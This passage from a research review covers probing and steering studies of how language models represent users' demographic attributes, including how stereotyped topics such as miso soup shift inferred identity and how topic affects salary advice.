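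As with harmfulness, the steering results are better evidence than the accuracy scores that the model has a usable representation of its user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) adds to this evidence. It compresses what a model represents about its user into 128 numbers, from which probes can recover the user's attributes. Changing these numbers shifts the model's beliefs about the user. But steering results are also ambiguous, because a direction that only makes stereotypically female topics more likely could produce answers that a judge matches to a woman.

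### Miso soup and a stated identity

Chen and colleagues' conversations conveyed the users' attributes largely through stereotypes, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn the stereotype instead of the attribute. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two by building conversations from templates. In some, the simulated user began by stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, while in others the user only said hello. In each of the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. These items were either neutral, such as bread, or ones that people associate with a group, such as miso soup.

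They trained their probes only on the opening introductions, including ones that revealed nothing, which were labeled "no information". The probes reached 100% accuracy on held-out introductions in all three models tested. The researchers then applied the probes to later parts of the conversations.

When the user hadn't stated a race, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of conversations in which the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0% to 24.6%. When topics stereotypically conflicted with the gender the user had stated, the probe on Llama assigned a different gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

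These errors have two possible explanations. The model's assumption about the user may have changed, in which case the probe detected it correctly. Or the probe may have responded to the topic itself, since activations after a discussion of miso soup differ from those after a short introduction. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the effect in Gemma, where the probe's predictions became more random even in neutral conversations.

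The models' behavior supports the first explanation, at least in part. Stereotypes also shifted how likely each model was to complete the sentence "I think the race of this user is" with each group. After stereotypically Asian topics came up, Llama wrote a story about the user's culture that included Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked directly about their race or gender, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. Asking a model directly would therefore not have revealed an assumption that influenced its other answers.

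Adding the probe's direction for the stated identity largely restored that identity. Steering toward "no information" worked less well, and when users had stated no identity, it generally made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often. The "no information" direction had matched its label on introductions, but adding it didn't remove the model's assumptions.

### Real conversations and their topics

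Real users seldom discuss one stereotypical interest after another. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used about 34,500 real conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their own attributes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by macro F1, which gives small groups as much weight as large ones. The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 at distinguishing all the groups and about 70 at distinguishing two groups of equal size.

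These scores are far below those for the written conversations, but the best achievable scores are probably lower too, because a chat about coffee shops may reveal little about a person's age. The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven attributes from one of the collections. Only on gender and English proficiency did it do better than always guessing the most common group. This is a rough guide to what is achievable, since a better model might find clues that Kimi missed, but it suggests that the probes' low scores come at least partly from the conversations and not only from the models' representations.

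The models' answers still depended on the conversation. The researchers added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. The recommended salary varied by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Where the averages for different groups of users differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups was $342 on average and at most $883.

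To explain the variation, the team predicted the answers from the users' attributes, the topic, the emotional tone and many other properties of the text. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work.

Topics vary with who the user is. Younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. When the analysis included topic, the influence of users' own attributes fell by about 15%.

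If the people looking for work in a set of conversations are mostly young, a feature that tracks job searches could be labeled "young user". Testing that label would require conversations with older people who are looking for work and younger people who are discussing something else.
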